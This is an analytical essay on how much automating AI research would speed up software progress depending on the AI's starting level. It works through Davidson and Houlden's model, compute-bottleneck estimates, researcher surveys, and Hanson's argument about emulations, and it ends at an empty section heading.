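# How the speed-up from automating AI research depends on the AI's level when automation begins

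## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to take over parts of AI research from skilled human workers. If they took over all of it, or if human-level researchers became plentiful in some other way, AI progress would speed up. The size of the speed-up depends on the *starting point*, meaning the software, hardware and AI help a project already has when the new labour is added.

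Suppose two laboratories are both working towards full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do every task of human AI researchers. At its present pace, the first needs another twenty years and the second another two. If each had a thousand times as many researchers, its work would speed up by less than a thousandfold, because extra people repeat one another's work and wait for the same computers. If the speed-up were tenfold, the first laboratory would finish in two years, saving eighteen, and the second in about ten weeks, saving 1.8 years. The first would save ten times as many years, but the second would have an AI system that can do research within three months, and could copy it onto every computer it can pay for, while the first would have to wait two years for such a system.

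### How AI progress is made

A laboratory trains an AI model by having computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on a large body of data. How capable the model becomes depends on the data, the amount of computation ("compute") and the algorithms, meaning the model's design and the training method. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine what goes into producing the algorithms. Researchers come up with ideas and run experiments on computers to find out which ones work. AI systems now help with this research, and they need computers to run on too. Experiments use most of the computers. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent nine tenths of its 2024 research compute on experiments and only a tenth on final training runs. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many researchers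 but the same computers, they would have many ideas they could not test, unless they learned to get more out of fewer or smaller experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithms by the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches an old result with a tenth of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. Each factor of ten is one *order of magnitude*, so a thousandfold gain is three orders. By their figures, better algorithms alone cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or nearly three orders of magnitude.

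*Effective compute* is the amount of compute an older algorithm would need to match the result of a training run, so it reflects both the raw compute used and improvements in algorithms. A run with 100 times the raw compute of a 2019 run, and with algorithms 700 times as efficient, has 70,000 times the effective compute, or about 4.8 orders of magnitude more. The *software level* is how much useful AI work a fixed amount of hardware yields with current algorithms and data, so buying more hardware does not raise it.

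These scales are less precise than they look. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect run from a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency each year to a tenfold one. The tenfold estimate covers the whole process of making a model, while the lowest covers only small runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. That same estimate rises to 2.5-fold a year for the largest runs, so the size of the gain depends on where one measures it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, raises a problem that better data would not solve. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual chess rating. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential if one measures the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and "twice as advanced" means little unless one names the scale.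 The essay also expresses doubt that even unlimited effective compute would make a system good at work whose results nobody can score cleanly.

### Two kinds of added labour

An *emulation*, or em, is a computer program that reproduces how a particular human brain works closely enough to do that person's job. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which anybody with a computer can turn it into a skilled worker by running an emulation. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reports Hanson's conclusion that such an economy would double in size within months, and notes that nobody in the model is smarter than an existing human.

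Suppose a laboratory has the hardware to run 10,000 emulations and sets them to work on an AI system that is still below human level. The emulations find an algorithm that makes the AI twice as efficient. The laboratory can still run only 10,000 emulations, because they use separate software that the algorithm doesn't improve.

With AI researchers the same discovery has a further effect. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* writes the amount of AI labour as

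$$L = C \times A$$

where *C* is the compute that the project devotes to research and *A* is the efficiency of the AI. If 10,000 AI researchers double their own efficiency, the same machines can run 20,000 of them, and the larger workforce looks for the next doubling. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, treat this loop, in which AI improves AI software, as the classic form of a runaway. The equation counts only how many researchers there are. AI researchers could also make their successors cleverer, which is why the Forethought essay regards the model as something of a lower bound.

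The two cases differ more in what the researchers work on than in what they are made of. Emulations that worked on making emulation software cheaper to run would be improving their own kind, and each success would increase their number. The emulations that matter for the starting point are those employed to work on a different kind of mind.

### Three meanings of "speed-up"

The two laboratories from the beginning show how much this word matters. Suppose we change only the first laboratory's speed-up. It is twenty years from its goal and short of computers for experiments, so a thousand times the labour makes it only five times as fast. The second laboratory, two years from its goal, still works ten times as fast.

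A speed-up can mean the immediate change of pace. This *initial speed-up* is the factor by which software progress is faster just after the labour arrives than in a stated earlier period. It is ten for the later project and five for the earlier one. The comparison period has to be stated because a laboratory close to its goal may already have had a good deal of AI help during it, and a tenfold gain on a fast pace gives faster progress than a tenfold gain on a slow one.

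Others mean the years saved on the way to a target. The first laboratory now needs four years instead of twenty, so it saves sixteen. The second still saves 1.8 years, and no initial speed-up could save it more than two.

A third usage counts the years of progress, at the old pace, that fit into one calendar year. While the pace holds steady, this number equals the initial speed-up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a steady tenfold acceleration gives a decade of human-only progress every year, and describes that as dangerous enough without any runaway. If the pace changes, the same initial speed-up can produce very different counts. Suppose the second laboratory starts at ten times the old pace, but its software has room for only four more years' worth of improvement before it is as good as its hardware allows. The laboratory uses that up in about five months and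 stops, so it fits four years of progress into its first year, while the slower project fits five. If there is ample room instead, and the finished AI joins the research after ten weeks, the second laboratory could fit in far more than ten years.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's formula

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of how AI research might speed itself up. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers date it to 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

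"Unquestionably" is too strong, because a better designer makes a better machine, but Good's argument doesn't establish how much better. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who said the issue was what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each step brings a smaller increase than the one before, the total increase can converge to a limit, and then there is no explosion. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue, in economic terms, that Good's conclusion fails if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if the loop has to wait for something that AI does not supply.

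Yudkowsky illustrates the issue with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that the physicist Enrico Fermi ran in 1942. Whether the reaction could sustain itself depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by causing fissions. Adding layers of uranium raised *k*, and Fermi calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th layer and the 57th. Neutrons fed into a much smaller pile would start a reaction that died away, while the same neutrons fed into a pile of 57 layers would multiply. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing from analogy, and he is right not to, since nobody can calculate the equivalent threshold for AI. But the example does help distinguish the size of a push from the state of the system that receives it, which are easy to confuse.

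The speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each generation takes as well as on *k*. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach that *k*, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the corresponding quantity in AI research the generation time, the time one trip round the feedback loop takes. It ranges from seconds for changes to the software wrapped around a finished model, to months for a better pretraining method, to decades for a new way of making chips.

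Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, gave the argument a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter for a reading group, states it this way:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise around human level, as investors took notice and the AI began to contribute, while recalcitrance held steady or fell. He concluded that going from human level to far beyond it would probably take between minutes and a few years. The summariser did not find this argument convincing.

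The formula is close to a definition, so what it implies depends on how effort and difficulty change as the AI improves. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) writes effort as αI + β, where *I* is the system's intelligence, αI is the work it does on itself and β is everyone else's work. If difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

Emulations enter this equation through β and AI researchers through αI. Because the two terms are added, the gain from more outside labour depends on how much effort the AI already supplies. If the people on a project supply 100 units of effort and their AI supplies none, a thousandfold increase in outside labour raises the total a thousandfold, assuming effort is proportional to headcount. If the AI already supplies 900 units, the same increase raises the total from 1,000 to 100,900, a factor of about 101. The second project is past what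 Bostrom called the crossover, where most of the effort comes from the AI itself.

Benthall then assumes that difficulty also rises linearly with intelligence. Intelligence no longer grows at the first model's rate but climbs by about the same amount each year, because every gain in effort is matched by an equal gain in difficulty. He suggests this might happen because a system makes the easiest improvements first and has to search longer for the rest.

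Benthall's further claim that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance looks wrong. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expected diminishing returns from using drugs, public health and the internet to raise intelligence, and eventually from improving emulations. He thought the difficulty of improving AI algorithms was hard to judge, and that it could even fall suddenly if everything but one last insight were already in place. Benthall can fairly say that Bostrom's case for a rapid rise in intelligence relies on the difficulty not growing much during that rise, and that it gives little reason to expect this.

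A commenter on the reading-group summary objects on different grounds, and this seems to me the better objection, at least for AI built in stages. Bostrom had suggested that a new human-level AI might improve quickly and with little effort by reading the whole internet or moving to more hardware. The commenter asks why its makers wouldn't already have made such easy gains on the way to human level. Easy gains add to the speed-up only if they are still available when AI starts doing the research. The commenter was right about reading in the case of language models, whose makers trained them on much of the public internet long before any of them could do a researcher's job.

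### What "where the AI stands" contains

"How advanced the AI is" therefore covers several quantities that can vary separately. A project may be close to human-level work and still have enormous room to improve, since human ability is not necessarily the best that a given computer can do. Another may be far from its target and lack the hardware to run a large staff of AIs. The help that a project already gets from AI also has several parts. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, separates the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks. In the table, *effective limits* are the level beyond which AI software cannot become more efficient on given hardware.

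| Quantity | How to state it | What it does to the effect of new labour |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target | Orders of magnitude of effective compute, or years at the old pace | Caps the years that the labour can save |
| Difficulty of the next improvement | Research effort per doubling of the software level | Sets how far a given effort moves the software |
| Hardware for researchers | Compute for running emulations or AI researchers, and for their experiments | Limits how many can work and how much they can test |
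| Help from earlier AI | Share of research tasks that AI does, and how well it does them | Raises the old pace, so that the same addition is a smaller multiple of it |
| Room before effective limits | Orders of magnitude between the present software level and the limit | Decides how long fast progress can last |

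## What extra research labour does to the pace of progress

Adding researchers speeds up software progress by some factor. In the simplest economic model of research, that factor is the same whether the software is primitive or advanced. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply this model to an AI company with a fixed stock of computers. It has two equations:

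$$\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta} \qquad\qquad R = L^{\alpha}\,C^{1-\alpha}$$

*S* is the software level, and *dS/dt* is how fast it rises. *R* is the company's research effort, which combines *L*, the labour of its researchers, with *C*, the compute it has for experiments. The other letters are constants. α is the *elasticity* of research effort with respect to labour, so if α is 0.5, one per cent more labour adds half a per cent to research effort. In this model the elasticity stays the same however many researchers there are. λ is at most one and accounts for duplicated work among people working at the same time. β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. A given effort would improve the software by the same percentage every year if β were zero, but that percentage shrinks as *S* rises if β is positive. The constant *a* only fixes the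 units.

Dividing the first equation by *S*, and writing out *R* in full, gives the growth rate of software:

$$g = a\,L^{\alpha\lambda}\,C^{(1-\alpha)\lambda}\,S^{-\beta}$$

If the company multiplies its labour by *m* and changes nothing else, the growth rate changes by the factor

$$\frac{g_{\text{after}}}{g_{\text{before}}} = \frac{(mL)^{\alpha\lambda}}{L^{\alpha\lambda}} = m^{\alpha\lambda}$$

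*S* has the same value before and after the new labour arrives, so it cancels out.

Suppose β is 0.25, and two companies have equal staff and computers, but one has software 10,000 times as good. Its improvements are harder to find, so its software doubles every thirty months, while the other company's doubles every three. Both companies then increase their research staff tenfold. With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, the values Davidson and Houlden use, progress at each company becomes 10^0.3 times as fast, or about twice as fast. The less advanced company now doubles its software every six weeks, while the more advanced one still takes ten times as long, at fifteen months.

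### When the researchers are AIs

So far the labour has come from outside and stayed constant once it arrived. AI researchers multiply as their own software improves, so *L* grows in proportion to *S*. Putting *S* in place of *L* in the growth rate gives

$$g \propto S^{\alpha\lambda-\beta}$$

with compute still fixed. When software doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^(αλ), while the greater difficulty of the next improvement divides it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if αλ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that

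$$r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

is larger than one.

The ratio αλ/β is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. To see why, suppose a company with a fixed stock of computers doubles its workforce every year, so that its cumulative research input eventually doubles every year too. The added researchers multiply software's growth rate by 2^(αλ) each year. If software doubles *r* times a year, rising difficulty divides the growth rate by 2^(βr) each year. The growth rate is steady when these two effects cancel, so βr = αλ and *r* = αλ/β. Past data on researchers and software are therefore enough to estimate *r*, without knowing α, λ or β separately. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used such data to argue that the feedback could overcome the diminishing returns.

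For example, if αλ = 0.3 and *r* = 2.5, each doubling of software takes 12 per cent less time than the one before, and the pace of progress doubles after five or six doublings. With the same αλ but *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the one before.

The initial jump in pace depends on α and λ but not on β, which measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Two companies could both become fifteen times as fast on the day that AIs take over their research, and then one could accelerate while the other slowed down because β is higher in its line of work. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the initial speed-up makes everything that follows take half as long.

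### Thirty copies at thirty times human speed

Calculating the jump requires specifying how much labour full automation adds. A company might automate its research with AIs that do only slightly more work than its staff did, or with a million AIs that are each far better than any of its staff. Davidson and Houlden set the threshold at the point where a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much labour.

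They admit that the choice is partly arbitrary. A threshold of ten times the human labour would put the starting point where the acceleration was still mild, while a threshold of 100,000 times would put it after a large part of the acceleration had happened. If the labour consisted entirely of extra copies, the formula would give a speed-up of 2 at the lower threshold and 32 at the higher one. Two estimates of "the speed-up from full automation" are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same amount of labour.

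For the 900-fold case they treat copies and speed separately. Thirty copies of a researcher partly duplicate one another's work, so both λ and α reduce their contribution. One researcher who thinks thirty times as fast has no such problem, so only α applies:

$$\text{copies: } 30^{\alpha\lambda} = 30^{0.3} \approx 2.8 \qquad \text{speed: } 30^{\alpha} = 30^{0.5} \approx 5.5$$

Multiplied together, these make software progress about 15 times as fast. The same 900-fold increase in research labour would make it only 7.7 times as fast if it came entirely from copies working at human speed, and 30 times as fast if it came entirely from faster thinking.

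This estimate depends on α, which nobody has measured well. The speed-up would be about 5 if α were 0.3 instead of 0.5, and about 45 if it were 0.7.

### Asking researchers

Because the formula leaves so much open, Davidson and Houlden also draw on researchers' judgement. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked how much faster AI would advance in the same scenario of 30 copies at 30 times human speed. The answers ranged from 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more compute, so they double the mean to get a speed-up of 10 for software alone. When the interviewers asked about particular sources of gain one at a time, such as experiments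 without bugs, the mean was 14, or 28 for software alone.

These averages settle little, because the researchers disagreed about both the size of the initial speed-up and whether it would then grow or fade. One expected three years' worth of progress to take two years and thirty years' worth to take ten, so the speed-up would grow from 1.5 to 3. Another expected three years' worth in less than four months but ten years' worth in three or four years, so a tenfold speed-up would soon fade. The figure of twenty came from one person, who expected sixty years of progress in three.

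The figure of 28 is the weaker of the two. One researcher guessed that better-designed experiments would give a factor of two to four, and better use of people and machines a factor of 10 to 100. The lowest figures this person gave for the four sources of gain multiply to 400. Another researcher's highest figures multiply to about 1.5, though this researcher expected AI progress as a whole to be at least three times as fast. The separate answers don't match the overall ones, and an average over five people depends heavily on who they are. The interviewers found the five through their own professional contacts and thought they represented people who expect fast progress. The interviewers also told them to assume that compute would keep growing as it had in recent years, whereas Davidson and Houlden hold it fixed.

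In *Takeoff Forecast*, the part of the AI 2027 scenario that deals with the speed of progress after automation, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) instead considered how much a shortage of compute slows researchers. If a company has far more researchers and the same computers, each researcher has less compute. They asked AI researchers how much slower they would be with a tenth of their compute, and the answer was about 40 per cent. With some further assumptions, this implies a speed-up of 21 in the 30-by-30 case. But that case has 900 times less compute for each unit of labour, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the tenfold reduction they asked about.

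Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried listing the gains directly. Their "superhuman coder" is an AI that matches a company's best programmer and is thirty times as fast, with thirty times as many copies as there are human researchers, all running on five per cent of the company's compute. They suppose that it would make coding about a hundred times as fast. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next, so they estimate that overall progress would be only five times as fast. If only coding sped up, it would have to take up four fifths of the research cycle to produce a fivefold gain. They reach five by adding other benefits, such as smaller experiments, better priorities and less wasted compute.

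For an AI that also matches the best human researchers at choosing experiments, the same kind of list gave a speed-up of 417. But they used 25 in their forecast, a figure that combines several methods and relies most on surveys. A gap that wide is a good reason not to take the more precise-looking numbers literally. They have since replaced the forecast with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which AI that falls short of full automation gives smaller speed-ups.

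Davidson and Houlden had speed-up estimates of 10, 28, 21 and 15 for their 900-fold case, and 5 for the somewhat less capable coder. They settled on a range of 2 to 32 times the pace of software progress in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. They treat every doubling within that range as equally likely, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 has the same one-in-four chance as one between 16 and 32. If hardware is fixed and software was responsible for half of recent progress, the median speed-up would make overall AI progress four times as fast.

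They put the median below all four estimates because, before full automation arrives, weaker AI systems will already have sped up research and used up some of the easiest improvements. *S* still cancels out when one compares the pace just before the new labour arrives with the pace just after. But if the comparison period is several years earlier, *S* has risen in the meantime and improvements have become harder to find. With β at 0.25, a sixteenfold rise in software since that period would cut the measured speed-up from 15 to about 7.6, unless the company had also added people or computers.

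### When the computers run short

The jump is the same at every software level only because α is constant. This also means that a company with enough researchers could progress as fast as it liked with a single computer, which is hard to believe of a real laboratory. Suppose instead that research effort follows

$$R = \frac{1}{0.5/L + 0.5/C}$$

This formula is an illustration, chosen because it is easy to work by hand, and nobody has shown that AI research follows it. If *C* is 1, the compute term keeps the denominator above 0.5 however large *L* becomes, so *R* stays below 2.

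If the company starts with *L* = 1, its research effort is 1, and multiplying its labour by 900 raises that to 1.998, roughly double. If it starts with *L* = 10, its effort is already 1.82, and the same increase in labour raises it to just under 2, a gain of only a tenth. At a company with *L* = 0.1, which has many computers for each researcher, the same increase multiplies research effort by 11.

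At *L* = 1, one per cent more labour adds half a per cent to research effort, the same elasticity as in Davidson and Houlden's model. At *L* = 10, it adds less than a tenth of a per cent, because the researchers spend most of their time waiting for computers. Duplicated work makes the gain in pace smaller still. With λ at 0.6 to account for it, software progress at the two companies becomes 1.5 and 1.06 times as fast, respectively.

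The AI's starting level now affects the size of the jump as well as the pace that the jump multiplies. If a company's AI already does a great deal of research, its *L* is high, so a further 900-fold increase in research labour adds little to its research effort. But the software level affects the jump only by changing the balance between labour and compute. If the company with *L* = 10 had ten times as many computers, the 900-fold increase would again double its research effort.

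The illustration also helps in judging a thought experiment that Davidson and Houlden borrow from the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland. It suggests that if an AI company would get almost nothing done with a thirtieth of its present researchers, each thinking at a thirtieth of normal speed, then having 30 times as many, each thinking 30 times as fast, might help enormously. With a constant α it would, because the losses and gains mirror each other. In the illustration, however, cutting labour 900-fold from *L* = 1 reduces research effort by a factor of about 450, while raising labour 900-fold only doubles research effort, so a company that would get almost nothing done with far less labour may still gain little from having far more.

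Both formulas belong to a family that economists use to describe how far one input can stand in for another:

$$R = \left(0.5\,L^{\rho} + 0.5\,C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, equals 1/(1−ρ). It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company would raise its compute per researcher if researchers became one per cent more expensive relative to compute. Economists call two inputs substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one. If labour and compute are complements, fixed compute puts a ceiling on what more labour can do. The illustration uses ρ = −1, and Davidson and Houlden's model uses the borderline case, ρ = 0. The ceilings in the table come from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and the gains follow from the formula with *C* = 1.

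| ρ | σ | Ceiling on *R* | Gain from 900 times the labour, starting at *L* = 1 | The same, starting at *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 10 | 5.5 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 17 | 12 |
| 0 | 1 | None | 30 | 30 |

The last row gives 30 rather than 15 because the table does not deduct for duplicated work. It is the only row in which the gain does not depend on where the company starts.

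### Whether thought can replace experiments

Researchers disagree about which row of the table is closest to AI research. Some at Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, argued for strong complements. They cited economists' estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were like manufacturing, unlimited labour could make it only about six times as fast. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum speed-up between 2 and about 100 times.

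Davidson replied to this argument in the Forethought essay in April 2025. He points out that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automating AI research could change it by a factor of many thousands. He is right, but this only gives us reason to distrust the low ceiling, and doesn't support a high one. He also notes that substitution tends to be easier in the long run, because people find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks. That might be optimistic, since finding out which new ways of working succeed could take experiments.

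He also objects that the economic estimates cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. This supports large speed-ups in general, but it is irrelevant to the 30-by-30 case, in which the AIs are no more capable than the people they replace.

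Davidson's most important argument is that research is limited by the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so better software increases both inputs to research. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, which also keep growing. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence that progress does not need a fixed number of large experiments for every improvement. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years and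 could have made up for the fall in experiments.

Davidson also considers a ceiling below tenfold implausible, given everything that abundant labour could do to improve experiments, and he concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Because he infers this range from a judgement about how large the speed-up could be, the range can't be used as separate evidence for a large speed-up. The table also suggests that the choice of ρ within the range matters sooner than he claims, which is only once labour has grown about 100,000-fold. At 900 times the labour, research effort grows tenfold if ρ is −0.2 and thirtyfold if ρ is 0. If ρ is −0.2, the gain falls by almost half when the company starts with ten times as much labour.

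Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at AI companies instead of using estimates from factories. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds by spending a larger share of its research budget on compute and a smaller share on staff, compute and labour are substitutes. The data cover staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

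They then repeated the calculation with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. This number is research compute divided by the compute of the company's training runs, so an experiment takes more compute as the largest models grow. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

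These results differ widely, and so do their consequences for a runaway. In the notation used above, if σ equals one, Whitfill and Wu's condition for explosive growth with fixed hardware reduces to *r* > 1. If σ is above one, labour can eventually replace compute, so α drops out and the condition becomes λ > β, which is easier to meet. If σ is below one, research effort cannot rise above its ceiling, so growth becomes explosive only if β is negative, meaning improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

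Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption most weakens the estimate based on experiments, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every company in every year. The calculation therefore cannot show how companies respond when they can run more or fewer experiments, and it rules out the decline that Davidson describes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

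The estimate based on raw compute has better data behind it, but it is less stable than the headline figure suggests. Restricting the sample to 2020 onwards lowered σ to 1.49, with a wide margin of error, and calculating compute prices differently lowered it to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. The paper also points out that if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but it changed it completely. The paper calls for caution and does not choose between the two versions, so its findings are inconclusive.

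Later work has not resolved this. Cunningham and colleagues list compute for experiments, for running AIs and for training as separate possible bottlenecks, any of which could weaken the link between more capable AI and better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour in research but leaves out experimental compute, though it acknowledges that this compute could be a strong complement to labour.

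How much extra research labour speeds up progress depends largely on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what they now learn from large ones. The five people in the Forethought interviews gave practical reasons for both answers. Companies already test most ideas at small scale, and the main constraint on a small experiment is the time it takes to write the code, which abundant AI labour would cut to almost nothing. One researcher added that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for particular tasks, uses little compute and is held back more by a shortage of talent than of compute. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher's example was training a model on human ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. A company that could experiment only on models the size of GPT-2 might have tried that method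 and dropped it, however many researchers it had.

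## Emulated researchers joining an unfinished AI project

In *The Age of Em*, his book about an economy of emulations, Robin Hanson assumes that emulations arrive before ordinary human-level AI, which people program or train without copying a brain. Critics objected that the order would hardly matter, because emulations would finish ordinary AI within hours of arriving. Hanson replied that emulations would bring ordinary AI much sooner, but the wait would still be very long in the emulations' subjective time.

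### Ten doublings of the economy

Hanson's argument begins with how far AI has come. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the parts of AI he knew best had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. He put the same question to other researchers, and according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, most of them thought their own subfields had come less than 10 per cent of the way. At 5 to 10 per cent every twenty years, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

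The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so it doubles about twenty times in three centuries. Hanson argues that economies grow mainly through innovation, and that AI is one field of innovation among many. If AI keeps pace with the others, each doubling of the economy brings it a twentieth of the way to human level, however long the doubling takes. He expects an economy of emulations to double every month or faster. If emulations arrive when AI is halfway to human level, the remaining ten doublings would take at most ten months instead of 150 years.

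Hanson worked out only the halfway case, but the same arithmetic covers an earlier or later arrival.

| AI's position when emulations arrive | Doublings left | Time left without emulations | Time left with them | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the way | 18 | 270 years | 18 months | 268.5 |
| Halfway | 10 | 150 years | 10 months | 149.2 |
| Nine tenths of the way | 2 | 30 years | 2 months | 29.8 |

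AI progress becomes 180 times as fast in every row, yet the speed-up saves nine times as many years in the first row as in the last. The wait would also feel longer to the emulations than to the humans around them. Hanson expects a typical emulation to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy, which means running at least 1,200 times as fast as a human. At 1,200 times human speed, ten months would feel like a thousand years, and the two months in the last row would feel like two centuries.

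He thinks emulations might speed up AI research relative to other fields, because researchers could inspect an emulated brain in detail and experiment on it. He doubts that this would even double AI's relative pace, since other people's tangled code is hard to learn from. If it did, the ten doublings would shrink to five. But he also expects hardware to improve more slowly than in the past, and much of the growth in an emulation economy to come from making more emulations instead of from new ideas. If half of the growth came from making more emulations, AI would need twenty doublings to make the same progress.

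### The hundred-billion-fold speed-up

Hanson was arguing against a much larger number. Suppose a million emulations work on AI, each of them a hundred times as productive as an average researcher and each running a million times as fast as a human. If the world previously had a thousand average researchers in the field, the workforce has grown by a factor of

$$\frac{10^{6}\times 10^{2}\times 10^{6}}{10^{3}} = 10^{11}$$

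If progress rose in proportion, three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

Hanson first objects that an emulation running a million times as fast costs at least a million times as much, so a million of them would cost at least as much as a trillion emulations at human speed. The emulation economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could spend that much on AI, and most of the age he describes could pass before then.

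He also points out that fast emulations could speed up almost any field that does not have to wait for slow physical processes. AI would then advance quickly in absolute terms, but not much faster than everything else, and his count of economic doublings would still hold.

His third reason concerns the factor of a hundred for quality. Some researchers publish far more than others, but Hanson doubts that young copies of them would do so again in new fields. Researchers differ much less in how much they could have been expected to produce beforehand than in how much they actually produced.

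Finally, he argues that useful innovation rises much more slowly than the number of researchers, because most of it comes from outside formal research and advances in one field depend on advances in others. Where economists have measured the relation, he says, progress grows more like the square root of the number of researchers. If progress were proportional to that number, countries that spend more on research should also grow much faster, but the link in the data is modest at most.

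The square root reduces the claim a great deal. A workforce 10^11 times as large would make progress about 316,000 times as fast, so three centuries of work would take a little over eight hours. If we also drop the factor of a hundred for quality, the work takes three and a half days. With Davidson and Houlden's constants, under which progress rises with the 0.3 power of labour, the original tenth of a second becomes about eight weeks. All of these times are still much shorter than the twenty months that Hanson's own schedule allows for the whole distance, so diminishing returns alone cannot support his conclusion. He also needs the first two reasons, which concern how much labour goes into AI.

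Under the square-root rule, a 180-fold speed-up takes 32,400 times the labour. For a field that starts with a thousand researchers, that is about 32 million emulations running at human speed. If a government or company put more than that to work on AI, it would beat Hanson's schedule, even if every other field advanced as he expects. In his second reason, Hanson describes an economy that spreads its emulations across many fields, but that is no reason to think someone who badly wanted human-level AI would do the same.

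One reader expressed this objection in researcher-years. Fewer than 10,000 people working for at most four centuries supply at most 4 million researcher-years, and a large company could buy that much labour once emulations were cheap. Hanson does not accept researcher-years as the measure of what AI needs, because he thinks AI progress draws on innovation across the whole economy.

Hanson also suspects that algorithms improve because hardware does, which is one of the reasons for doubting a sudden take-off that Luke Muehlhauser lists from *The Age of Em*. If so, a great many extra researchers would achieve little until they had better computers. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a critique of the book, replies that the only study the book cites on this point shows algorithms and hardware improving at similar rates. Something else could have caused both, and the critique puts the chance that Hanson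 is right about this below one half.

### How the first premise has aged

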